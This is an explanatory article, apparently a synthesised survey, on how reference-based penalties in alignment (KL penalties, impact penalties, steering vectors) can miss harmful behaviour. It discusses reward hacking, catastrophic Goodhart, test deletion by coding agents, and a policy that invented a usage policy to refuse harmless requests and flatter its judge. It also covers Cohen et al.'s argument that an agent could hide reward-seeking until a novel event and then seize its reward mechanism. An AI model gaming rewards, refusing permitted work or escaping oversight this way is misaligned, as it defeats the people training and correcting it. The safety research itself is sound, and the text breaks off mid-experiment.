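# How reference points in alignment methods can hide dangerous behaviour

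## What it means to score behaviour against a reference

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems behave as their designers intend. In many of its methods, the designers pick a reference, such as an earlier version of the same model or a world in which the system does nothing, and use a formula to turn the difference between the system's behaviour and that reference into a number. A large number usually counts against the behaviour, while a number near zero does not. With this approach, the designers do not have to list every bad thing a system might do. But because the number measures distance from the reference rather than danger, a dangerous change can score near zero, and the question is when this happens.

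Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the reading, for instance turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. More generally, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the actions are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

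The thermostat's reward comes close to what its owner wants, but rewards for harder jobs often don't. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its output as the reward. This is a proxy reward, meaning that it only approximates what the designers want. With enough training, a policy can earn a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Lambert's examples include answers that sound confident and are longer but no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

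RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluent text. Developers commonly keep a frozen copy of this model, called the base policy or reference policy, for comparison.

Some methods instead compare what happens inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Activations are vectors, so researchers can add, subtract and average them.

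### Why designers use references

Designers cannot write down everything they value. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment. The task part is easier to specify, because the designer built the system for that task and has thought about it. The other part would have to cover whatever might go wrong while the system does the task. A penalty on large changes can roughly substitute for this second part, because people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves.

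Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a different reason to use a familiar policy as the reference. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and that the proxy may be trustworthy only within that range. In one example, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under typical driving, but the correlation breaks down when training maximises speed alone. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the familiar, or base, policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

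Staying near the base policy keeps training in the region where the proxy is still informative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, gives this as one purpose of its penalty. The penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the human raters were there to judge style.

### The common form

Both kinds of reference enter training through the same formula:

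training reward = proxy reward − λ × d(behaviour, reference)

Here d, the deviation measure, turns the difference from the reference into a number. The weight λ (sometimes written β) sets how much to subtract from the proxy reward for each unit of deviation.

In RLHF the behaviour is the new policy's distribution over answers, the reference is the base policy's distribution, and d is the KL divergence. Impact penalties, which researchers developed for agents acting in an environment, compare states of the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts from the reward a weight times the current state's deviation from a reference state, which the impact literature calls a "baseline". *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with a no-op, an action that does nothing, and penalises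 any change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Those goals can even be random, and the designer never has to say what counts as a side effect. The same form is also used outside training. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a language-model agent picks the action that maximises utility minus λ times the deviation from a default action. The deviation is the change in a group of overseers' scores.

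Activation steering also makes a comparison, but it involves no reward or penalty. In the version that Lambert describes, developers average the activations from responses that show a trait, average those from responses that suppress it, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the resulting steering vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A variant called mean-centring subtracts the average over a broad dataset instead. The subtraction removes whatever the two averages have in common, so here too a dangerous feature could be present in both and not appear in the result.

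How much the KL penalty matters depends on the kind of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it the most common way to prevent reward hacking with proxy rewards, but lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large models whose developers removed the penalty. Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* adds GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set its weight to zero. Developers have moved away from the penalty partly because a program can check the results of many such tasks, and these checks are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. The KL penalty is still standard where the reward comes from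 human preferences.

### KL divergence in one calculation

For a new policy P and a base policy Q, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all possible actions x. For each action one takes the log of the new probability divided by the old, and then averages these logs according to how often the new policy takes each action. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

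Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and can either repair the code or delete the test. The base policy repairs the code with probability 0.9 and deletes the test with probability 0.1. The trained policy does each with probability 0.5.

- Repair contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.294.
- Deletion contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.805.

The sum is 0.511 nats. If training had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1, so both logs and the divergence would be 0. Swapping the two policies gives 0.368, so their order matters. In the order that RLHF uses, the divergence is large when the new policy often does what the base policy seldom did, and it is infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy gave zero probability.

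Real language models have too many possible answers to sum over. Developers instead sample answers from the policy being trained, using prompts from the training set, and average the difference between the two models' log probabilities. This average therefore covers only those prompts and the sampled answers.

### Missed deviations, outweighed deviations and false alarms

A missed deviation is behaviour that departs harmfully from what the designers want but scores at or near zero. The harm is a departure from the designers' wishes, whereas the score measures distance from the reference. A sensible choice for "near zero" is the score that ordinary harmless variation receives, since no threshold could separate a harmful case scoring below that level from the harmless ones.

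Suppose instead that the coding agent's base policy already deleted the test half the time. The new policy behaves as before and does the same damage, but its KL divergence from the base policy is now 0 instead of 0.511. Increasing the weight λ has no effect, because it is multiplied by zero.

When a deviation is outweighed, the score does penalise the harmful departure, but the penalty is smaller than the reward gained. In the earlier example, the base policy chooses deletion 10% of the time. If deletion always receives a proxy reward of 1, because no test fails any more, and an attempted repair receives 0.6 on average, then moving from 10% to 50% deletion raises the average proxy reward from 0.64 to 0.80. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.051, so the move raises the overall score.

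The policy can score higher still by deviating further. As Lambert derives, the best policy under a KL penalty is the base policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. That policy deletes the test about 86% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 14% of the time at λ = 1. Raising λ further brings the rate closer to the base policy's 10%, but never below it. The excess over 10% remains because the reward outweighs the penalty for it, so a heavier penalty can shrink it. The 10% itself is part of the reference and incurs no penalty.

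Designers want an agent to accept the penalty for some deviations. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that could save a little time by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The penalty should be weighted so that it is larger than the small gain from the shortcut but smaller than the large reward for the omelette. This works as long as harmful shortcuts bring only small rewards. If walking through the vase earns a large reward, the agent breaks the vase despite receiving the full penalty.

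Increasing the weight, the obvious response, causes false alarms, where the score penalises harmless or even welcome changes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, eating the sushi counts as damage, so the agent scores better by taking it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

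Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which avoiding false alarms conflicts with preventing real harm. Their chemical plant earns reward for output and receives a penalty based on the mass of its waste. A kilogram of oxygen incurs the same penalty as a kilogram of poison, so a reaction with little waste, most of it toxic, can score better than one that releases plenty of harmless gas. Giving the penalty a high weight shuts the plant down, while a low weight risks releasing the poison.

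Penalties tied to a policy have a similar problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) considers tasks where the best policy lies far from the safe reference. In these tasks, a penalty weight λ high enough to suppress hacking also suppresses the improvements the designers wanted, "so no single λ separates the two". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the related point that a poor reference policy limits how good the trained policy can become, while a lower weight leaves it free to exploit errors in the reward. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who searches for the right value by lowering λ step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

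### Three places where the comparison can fail

A score can miss a harmful change because of the reference, the deviation measure, or the data used to compare behaviour with the reference. The base policy that already deleted tests half the time is an example of a faulty reference. KL divergence correctly measured deviation from that policy, but the result was useless as a warning.

A deviation measure can fail even with a sound reference. Krakovna and colleagues examine one measure in which the penalty depends only on whether the agent could still return the world to its baseline state. Breaking one vase makes this impossible and raises the penalty to its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no further penalty. They tried this measure with several baselines in small simulated worlds, and it failed with all of them, which is good evidence that the fault was in the measure. The choice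 of measure also matters when comparing policies. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies take, while a comparison of how often each policy reaches each state also reflects where those actions lead.

The data can be at fault even when the other two parts are fine. Suppose the coding agent deletes tests only when the prompt mentions a deadline. If no training prompt mentions one, the measured divergence is zero. If one prompt in a thousand does, that prompt's divergence of 0.511 nats adds only about 0.0005 nats to the average.

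Distinguishing a bad reference from a badly chosen dataset matters in practice because they need different fixes. A cleaner base policy, for example, does not fix a prompt set that contains no deadlines. The distinction is less sharp for activations, because the reference is often an average over a dataset, and in that case choosing the wrong dataset is the same mistake as choosing the wrong reference.

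The problem arises in eight cases. Three involve KL penalties. They occur when a rare action earns an extreme reward, when the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that imitates people and the situation is unfamiliar, and when the base policy is faulty or keeps changing. The fourth is preference training that uses only the gap between two answers. The fifth and sixth are impact penalties that compare the world with its starting state or with how it would be if the agent were inactive, and impact penalties that compare each action with doing nothing. The last two are steering vectors measured from an average activation, and comparisons of a model's activations with their original or usual state.

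## KL penalties and rare actions with extreme reward

Suppose an agent's base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million episodes, and training raises the rate to once in a thousand. The action is now a thousand times more common, but the KL divergence from the base policy is tiny.

- The disastrous action contributes 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) = 0.0069.
- Everything else contributes 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) = −0.0010.

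The sum is about 0.006 nats. A chatbot diverges from its base policy by the same amount if it used to open half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and now opens 55.4% with "Sure". No threshold on the divergence could block the disaster and still allow this harmless change, so the disaster is a missed deviation.

Now suppose the action earns a proxy reward of a million and every other action earns zero. The mean reward rises from 1 to 1,000. With λ = 0.1, the KL penalty for this gain of 999 is 0.0006.

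*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a KL penalty permits this kind of trade-off. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error in the reward. The results depend on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding some high value x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every t > 0, the product e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while log-normal and Pareto distributions have heavy ones. When two independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

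Theorem 1 of the paper concerns any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean. For any target mean, however high, and any KL budget, however small, there is another distribution whose mean is above the target and whose KL divergence from the original is below the budget.

The proof constructs a policy with high mean reward and low KL divergence from the reference policy. It raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t and scales all other probabilities down slightly. Each of these rewards exceeds t, so together they contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/Pr(X > t)), where X is the reward under the reference policy. If the tail of X falls like e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the divergence is about c at any threshold. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so for any c, raising the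 threshold pushes the divergence toward zero while the contribution to the mean stays at c or more.

The following figures apply the construction with c = 10 to one distribution of each kind.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the original tail is 1/t² | KL if the original tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
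| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

If the reward has light tails, however, Theorem 2 shows that limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and that the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero.

A language model chooses tokens, however, and doesn't directly control the distribution of rewards. Theorem 3 extends the result to settings where each action fully determines the next state and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation qualifies because each token is added to the end of the text and the reward model scores the finished answer. The proof constructs a new distribution over answers by multiplying the probability of every answer scoring above t by one factor and that of every other answer by another. Answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and original distributions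 over answers equals the divergence between the corresponding reward distributions. The new policy's next-token probabilities follow from the new distribution over answers. The bound applies to the whole answer, so the average divergence per token is no larger.

If V is light-tailed but errors make U heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore earn unlimited proxy reward while its true utility falls back to the base policy's level or lower. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which only guarantees that training achieves nothing useful. For serious harm, the rare action must also cause a very large loss. Theorem 1 covers that case too if applied to losses instead of rewards. When the base policy's losses are heavy-tailed, some policy with almost no divergence from it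 has an enormous expected loss.

The paper also has a positive result, Theorem 4. If the error X and the true utility V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The formula for the best policy suggests why. It multiplies each base probability by exp(U/λ), which equals exp(X/λ) · exp(V/λ), so when the error is independent of utility, selecting for error does not interfere with selecting for utility.

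### Tests of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy-tailed errors, a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on generated text were both roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The results on generated text matter more because nobody uses a random token generator as a base policy.

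Sampling is a poor way to study very rare events, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best had a reward of 2.2377 and a log probability of about −1,340 under the base model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats. The paper gives the gain in mean reward as 0.02571 but prints the calculation as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which equals 0.01905. The first figure would be correct if the base reward were −0.3329, so the calculation is probably missing a minus sign. Either gain is very small for a divergence of 13.35 nats, which would be enough for a policy to give only the best 1 in 630,000 of the base model's own answers.

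These tests are good evidence about two reward models of modest size. They measured the total reward, not the error in it, although a heavy-tailed error would usually make the total heavy-tailed too. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

Light tails alone do not make optimisation safe. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described over-optimisation, in which a policy's score from the reward model used in training keeps rising while its score from a more reliable "gold" model starts to fall. Theorem 4 would rule this out if the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of utility, though they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavy tails.

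They give an example in which the harm comes from the error's dependence on quality. Suppose the quality of answers follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy scores answers exactly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with a variance of 4 to the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. Yet as the score required to keep an answer rises, the average quality of the kept answers approaches zero, the average for all answers, because middling answers with large positive errors reach extreme scores more often than excellent answers do.

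### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training ends up at one. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed λ the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow. The opening example fits this view. At λ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the disastrous action by e^10,000,000 and so takes it practically every time. The divergence is then ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, which raises the penalty, but by far too little to prevent the change. For the best policy to take the action once in a thousand times, λ would have to be about 145,000.

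A limit on the divergence makes the low-KL policies more relevant. Lambert describes a controller used in early RLHF that raised the penalty weight when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent under such a limit that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks bring more reward, and the agent stays within the limit by hacking less often or lowering the quality of its answers. Once the reward from hacking is large, the agent loses much less reward by lowering quality than by hacking less often.

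They also tested this by training Pythia 1B on a deliberately faulty reward. This proxy reward added a heavy-tailed bonus, based on how often the word "the" appeared, to the score from a reward model that stood in for true utility. The controller's KL target was 0.5. The model at first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", but later filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. So ordinary training can exploit a heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty, at least when the error is easy to find. Readers can also easily notice a repeated word, unlike an action that occurs once in a thousand episodes.

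A rare action is harder to find. At 1,000 episodes per training step, an action with a one-in-a-million chance per episode occurs about once in 1,000 steps. The training algorithm determines how much that one occurrence affects the model. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. In a group of eight where seven answers get zero reward, the eighth gets a normalised score of about 2.6 whether its reward was ten or a million. Some variants omit the division, so the score grows in proportion to the reward.

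Clipping rewards to a fixed range rules out the theorem's unlimited gains, but the range has to be narrow to help. A cap of one million would not change the opening example. With a range of 0 to 9, the same change in behaviour could add at most 0.009 to the mean. Clipping also discards useful information when the extremes are real. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

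### What a batch of samples reveals

Developers estimate the divergence using a sample of answers, which may not include a rare action. Let r be the probability of a sampled answer under the base policy divided by its probability under the new one. The simplest estimator, K1, is −ln r. A popular alternative, K3, is r − 1 − ln r, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. Both approach the true divergence when averaged over enough samples.

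In the opening example, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no disaster. K1 then estimates the KL divergence as −0.001 nats and K3 as 0.0000005 nats, while the true value is 0.006 nats. Such a batch also contains none of the action's reward, so it does not directly reinforce the action. The underestimate matters more for oversight, because a developer who reads 100 transcripts from the new policy has less than a 10% chance of seeing the action.

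Second, an accurate estimate can still produce the wrong training update. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines code that adds the estimate to the training loss and differentiates it. This ignores that changing the policy also changes which answers it samples. With K1, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise and does not restrain the policy. With K3, the gradient for a single choice corresponds to the divergence with the two policies swapped, which penalises new behaviour much less. If the policy took the disastrous action half the time, the intended divergence would be 6.2 nats and the swapped one 0.7.

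*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested these choices by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy, and those runs were stable. Putting K1 in the loss made training unstable at several penalty weights, and putting K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss, which GRPO popularized, was stable despite its incorrect gradient, but configurations with correct gradients produced better models. A developer may therefore log an accurate KL value while training applies a different penalty or none.

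### A sweep of penalty weights

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a heavier KL penalty stops reward hacking. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge and trained a smaller judge, built on Qwen3-14B, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They trained Llama-3.1-8B using the smaller judge's scores as the reward, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy showed similar reward hacking at every weight, and the gold-standard judge scored it poorly by the end of training. Liu and colleagues note that Gao's team also found no measurable benefit from a KL penalty.

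The deviation here probably did increase the KL penalty, but the reward outweighed it. The scores have an upper limit of 9, so the unlimited rewards of Theorem 1 cannot arise. Pinsker's inequality also limits the change in the mean score to the width of its scale times √(KL/2). A three-point fall in the mean gold-standard score therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.22 nats over a whole answer, nearly forty times that of the opening example. A divergence that large is visible in the total, although it can look small per token when spread over hundreds of tokens.

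Two features of the set-up may have weakened the penalty. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which magnifies small score differences relative to the KL term as answers converge on the maximum score. The KL term is also part of the loss, where its effect depends on the estimator. The sweep is strong evidence that weights in this range did not work with this recipe. It does not show whether a weight well above 0.1 would have prevented the hacking, or how much useful learning it would also have prevented.

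The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, could also be manipulated. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with reasoning judges and no KL penalty, one of them learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade those requests, and praise its own refusal. Gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores, so its low scores are more informative than its high ones.

### Penalising the states visited

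Laidlaw and colleagues propose to change the deviation measure in two ways. They compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, and they replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 )

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, whereas chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. For the disastrous action the ratio is 1,000, so the chi-squared divergence is about 1.0, compared with 0.006 for KL. The chatbot's preference for "Sure" has a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.012, so the score now clearly separates it from the disaster. Comparing states would not be enough by itself, since Kwa and colleagues point out that their result also applies to a KL penalty on states.

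Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward and, based on it, subtract λ · √χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ · √(1 − ρ²). Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and ρ is its correlation with the true reward, both under the base policy. In the opening example σ is about 1,000, so the penalty is roughly 999 · √(1 − ρ²) against a gain of 999. If the correlation is weak, the penalty cancels almost the whole gain.

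A designer has to estimate σ and ρ, but a sample of 10,000 episodes from the base policy has a 99% chance of never including the action. If ordinary rewards vary by about 1, the designer will set λ to 1 or less, and a penalty of about 1 will not offset a gain of 999. The chi-squared measure makes the deviation visible, but choosing the weight still requires knowing about the rare event. The guarantee also assumes that ρ is positive, and an action that combines terrible consequences with the highest proxy reward can make ρ negative.

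The approach did well in experiments. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best λ for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
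| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

For glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing states rather than actions. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its actions, and still move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, and chi-squared scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs. Chi-squared worked over a wider range of λ, but selecting the best λ required the true reward, which designers do not normally have.

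In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that limiting such a divergence keeps the expected reward finite even for some heavy tails, provided the tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Log-normal and power-law tails fall more slowly, so the guarantee does not cover the heaviest-tailed errors. In their experiments, higher-order divergences kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did.

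### Current use of the KL term

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still presents a KL term as a typical part of RLHF. In its description, the reward comes at the end of the answer and the penalty is spread across the tokens. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalytic materials, uses a KL term partly to prevent "exploitative outputs" and estimates it from a single sampled answer at a time. According to Lambert, the open-instruct training library gives the term a fixed weight of 0.05 in the loss. Liu and colleagues left the term out of their main runs because it had not improved results.

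Developers of tool-using agents have largely dropped the KL penalty, and Lambert describes what is replacing it. Over twenty or more turns, the policy that generates the episodes can drift away from the one being trained, and this has become a more pressing cause of failure than distance from the original model. Newer methods therefore exclude tokens on which those two policies disagree too much. These methods compare the model with a very recent version of itself, so they don't limit how far it moves from its starting point over a whole run.

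If a program gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an action taken once in a thousand episodes can raise the mean reward by at most 0.001. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that dropping the KL penalty is riskier with learned reward models and language-model judges. Of the two, an unclipped reward model is more vulnerable to the failure described in Kwa's result, because its scores have no fixed upper limit.

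## KL penalties toward a model that imitates people, in unfamiliar situations

Most base policies are language models trained to predict human-written text, so developers hope a KL penalty will keep the new policy behaving roughly as a sensible person would. But the penalty measures distance from the model, not from a person, and the model can differ most from a person in situations the training data did not cover. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit this difference to pursue reward in ways no person would, while keeping the KL penalty small.

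The argument involves three policies. The demonstrator is a person or group whom the designers trust, at least to avoid certain bad outcomes. The imitator is a model that has learned to predict the demonstrator's actions, and it serves as the base policy. The agent is the policy that reinforcement learning produces while keeping the KL divergence from the imitator low. The argument doesn't depend on heavy-tailed errors in the reward, since it holds even if the agent's total reward always lies between 0 and 1.

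### Closeness to the imitator is not closeness to the demonstrator

Suppose each policy has to call heads or tails. The demonstrator always calls tails. The imitator has seen only a limited number of calls, so it gives heads a probability of 0.005. The agent copies the imitator exactly.

- The agent's divergence from the imitator is 0.
- The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.995) = 0.005 nats.
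- The agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because the agent sometimes calls heads and the demonstrator never does.

Two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart, because ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. KL divergence does not obey it, as Cohen and colleagues prove using a coin like this one. If calling heads is harmful, the agent can also call heads more often than the imitator does. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the agent could call heads 1.7% of the time.

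Training a better imitator does not reliably stop it from giving some probability to things people never do. A model that learns by prediction minimises KL(demonstrator‖imitator), which is an average over what the demonstrator does. This penalises the model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do, but very little for giving a small probability to something they never do. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning then depends on those small probabilities.

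The problem in this example comes from the reference, and measuring deviation differently could make it worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01 on that distance, an agent could cause a disaster 1% of the time even if the imitator were perfect and the demonstrator never caused one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward. Keeping the KL divergence finite at least rules out anything to which the reference assigns zero probability.

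### Why a careful imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that might predict the demonstrator's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), which then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts the actions observed so far. No computer can do this exactly, but theorists use it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

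The argument starts from the premise that a model that imitates people cannot rule out much in a new situation. For any program that predicts the demonstrator well, there is another that is identical except for an added instruction to pursue reward after event E first happens. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E favours the original over the altered copy.

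It also assumes that simple behaviours keep more probability than complicated ones. If the additional instruction takes Δ bits, the copy has 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. These bits have to encode the event, the reward function, the target a plan must reach to be good enough, and a fixed amount of code for searching through plans. The target depends on the probability of the history so far, which could be a very long number, but a rounded figure is enough. Even for a history with a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), the rounded figure takes only a few dozen bits.

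The third premise is that pursuing reward can also be simple. "Search for the actions with the highest reward and take them" is a short instruction, even when the resulting behaviour is complicated. If the agent receives its reward as a number in its observations, the reward function only has to add up those numbers.

Finally, the agent can amplify whatever probability the imitator leaves. Once E has happened, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that now pursue reward. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy itself gives it. That limits the policy's divergence from the imitator to Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life. (The paper's statement of the theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies, which makes the limit looser but still valid.)

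If the instruction took 100 bits, the whole switch to reward-seeking would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence, whether the agent then took a hundred actions or ten million. Before the event, the agent can imitate, which adds no KL divergence, and save its entire KL allowance for later. This works for any task that does not require urgent action.

Like the theorems on heavy tails, this theorem shows that a policy exists, but not that training would find it. It also does not show that the policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base that claim on earlier work on agents that maximise an imperfect reward. They worry that such an agent could permanently secure the highest possible reward by taking control of the mechanism that delivers it and stopping people from intervening. If the reward were harmless to maximise, the policy would be harmless too.

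The imitator by itself is much less worrying. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction. One is the "simplicity of optimality" argument that an imitator might learn a superhuman planner because such a planner is simpler to describe than a person. This argument resembles the third premise above, but one can reject it and still accept the premise. A behaviour with a weight of 2^(−100) will practically never appear in samples from the imitator, but it becomes a danger when reinforcement learning searches for it.

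### Why more training data helps so slowly

The limit in Theorem 1 does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen. But with more data, fewer simple events are still new, so any new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest such thing in your second month of life.

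The complexity of the simplest event yet to occur provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data, which rises only from 2.6 at a million observations to 3.3 at a trillion. The proof uses events of the form "the time is now step T". Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of a hundred", so there is always a simple event that has not yet happened.

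A simple new event may lie too far ahead to matter, however. The proof covers every future step, including steps no real agent will reach, so it does not show that such events happen often. As evidence that they do, the paper cites self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets did not include.

In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that if an agent understands a new situation well enough to predict reward, the imitator should understand it well enough to predict normal behaviour. Another participant replied that reward generalises to more situations than behaviour does, since one might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria or winning at chess even if no person would take the same steps. The theorem also holds even if the objection is correct, because the imitator can predict normal behaviour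 with near certainty in the new situation and the small probability it leaves for other behaviour is still enough for the agent to exploit.

### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens with a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that had not been trained as an assistant, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a separate model rated the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

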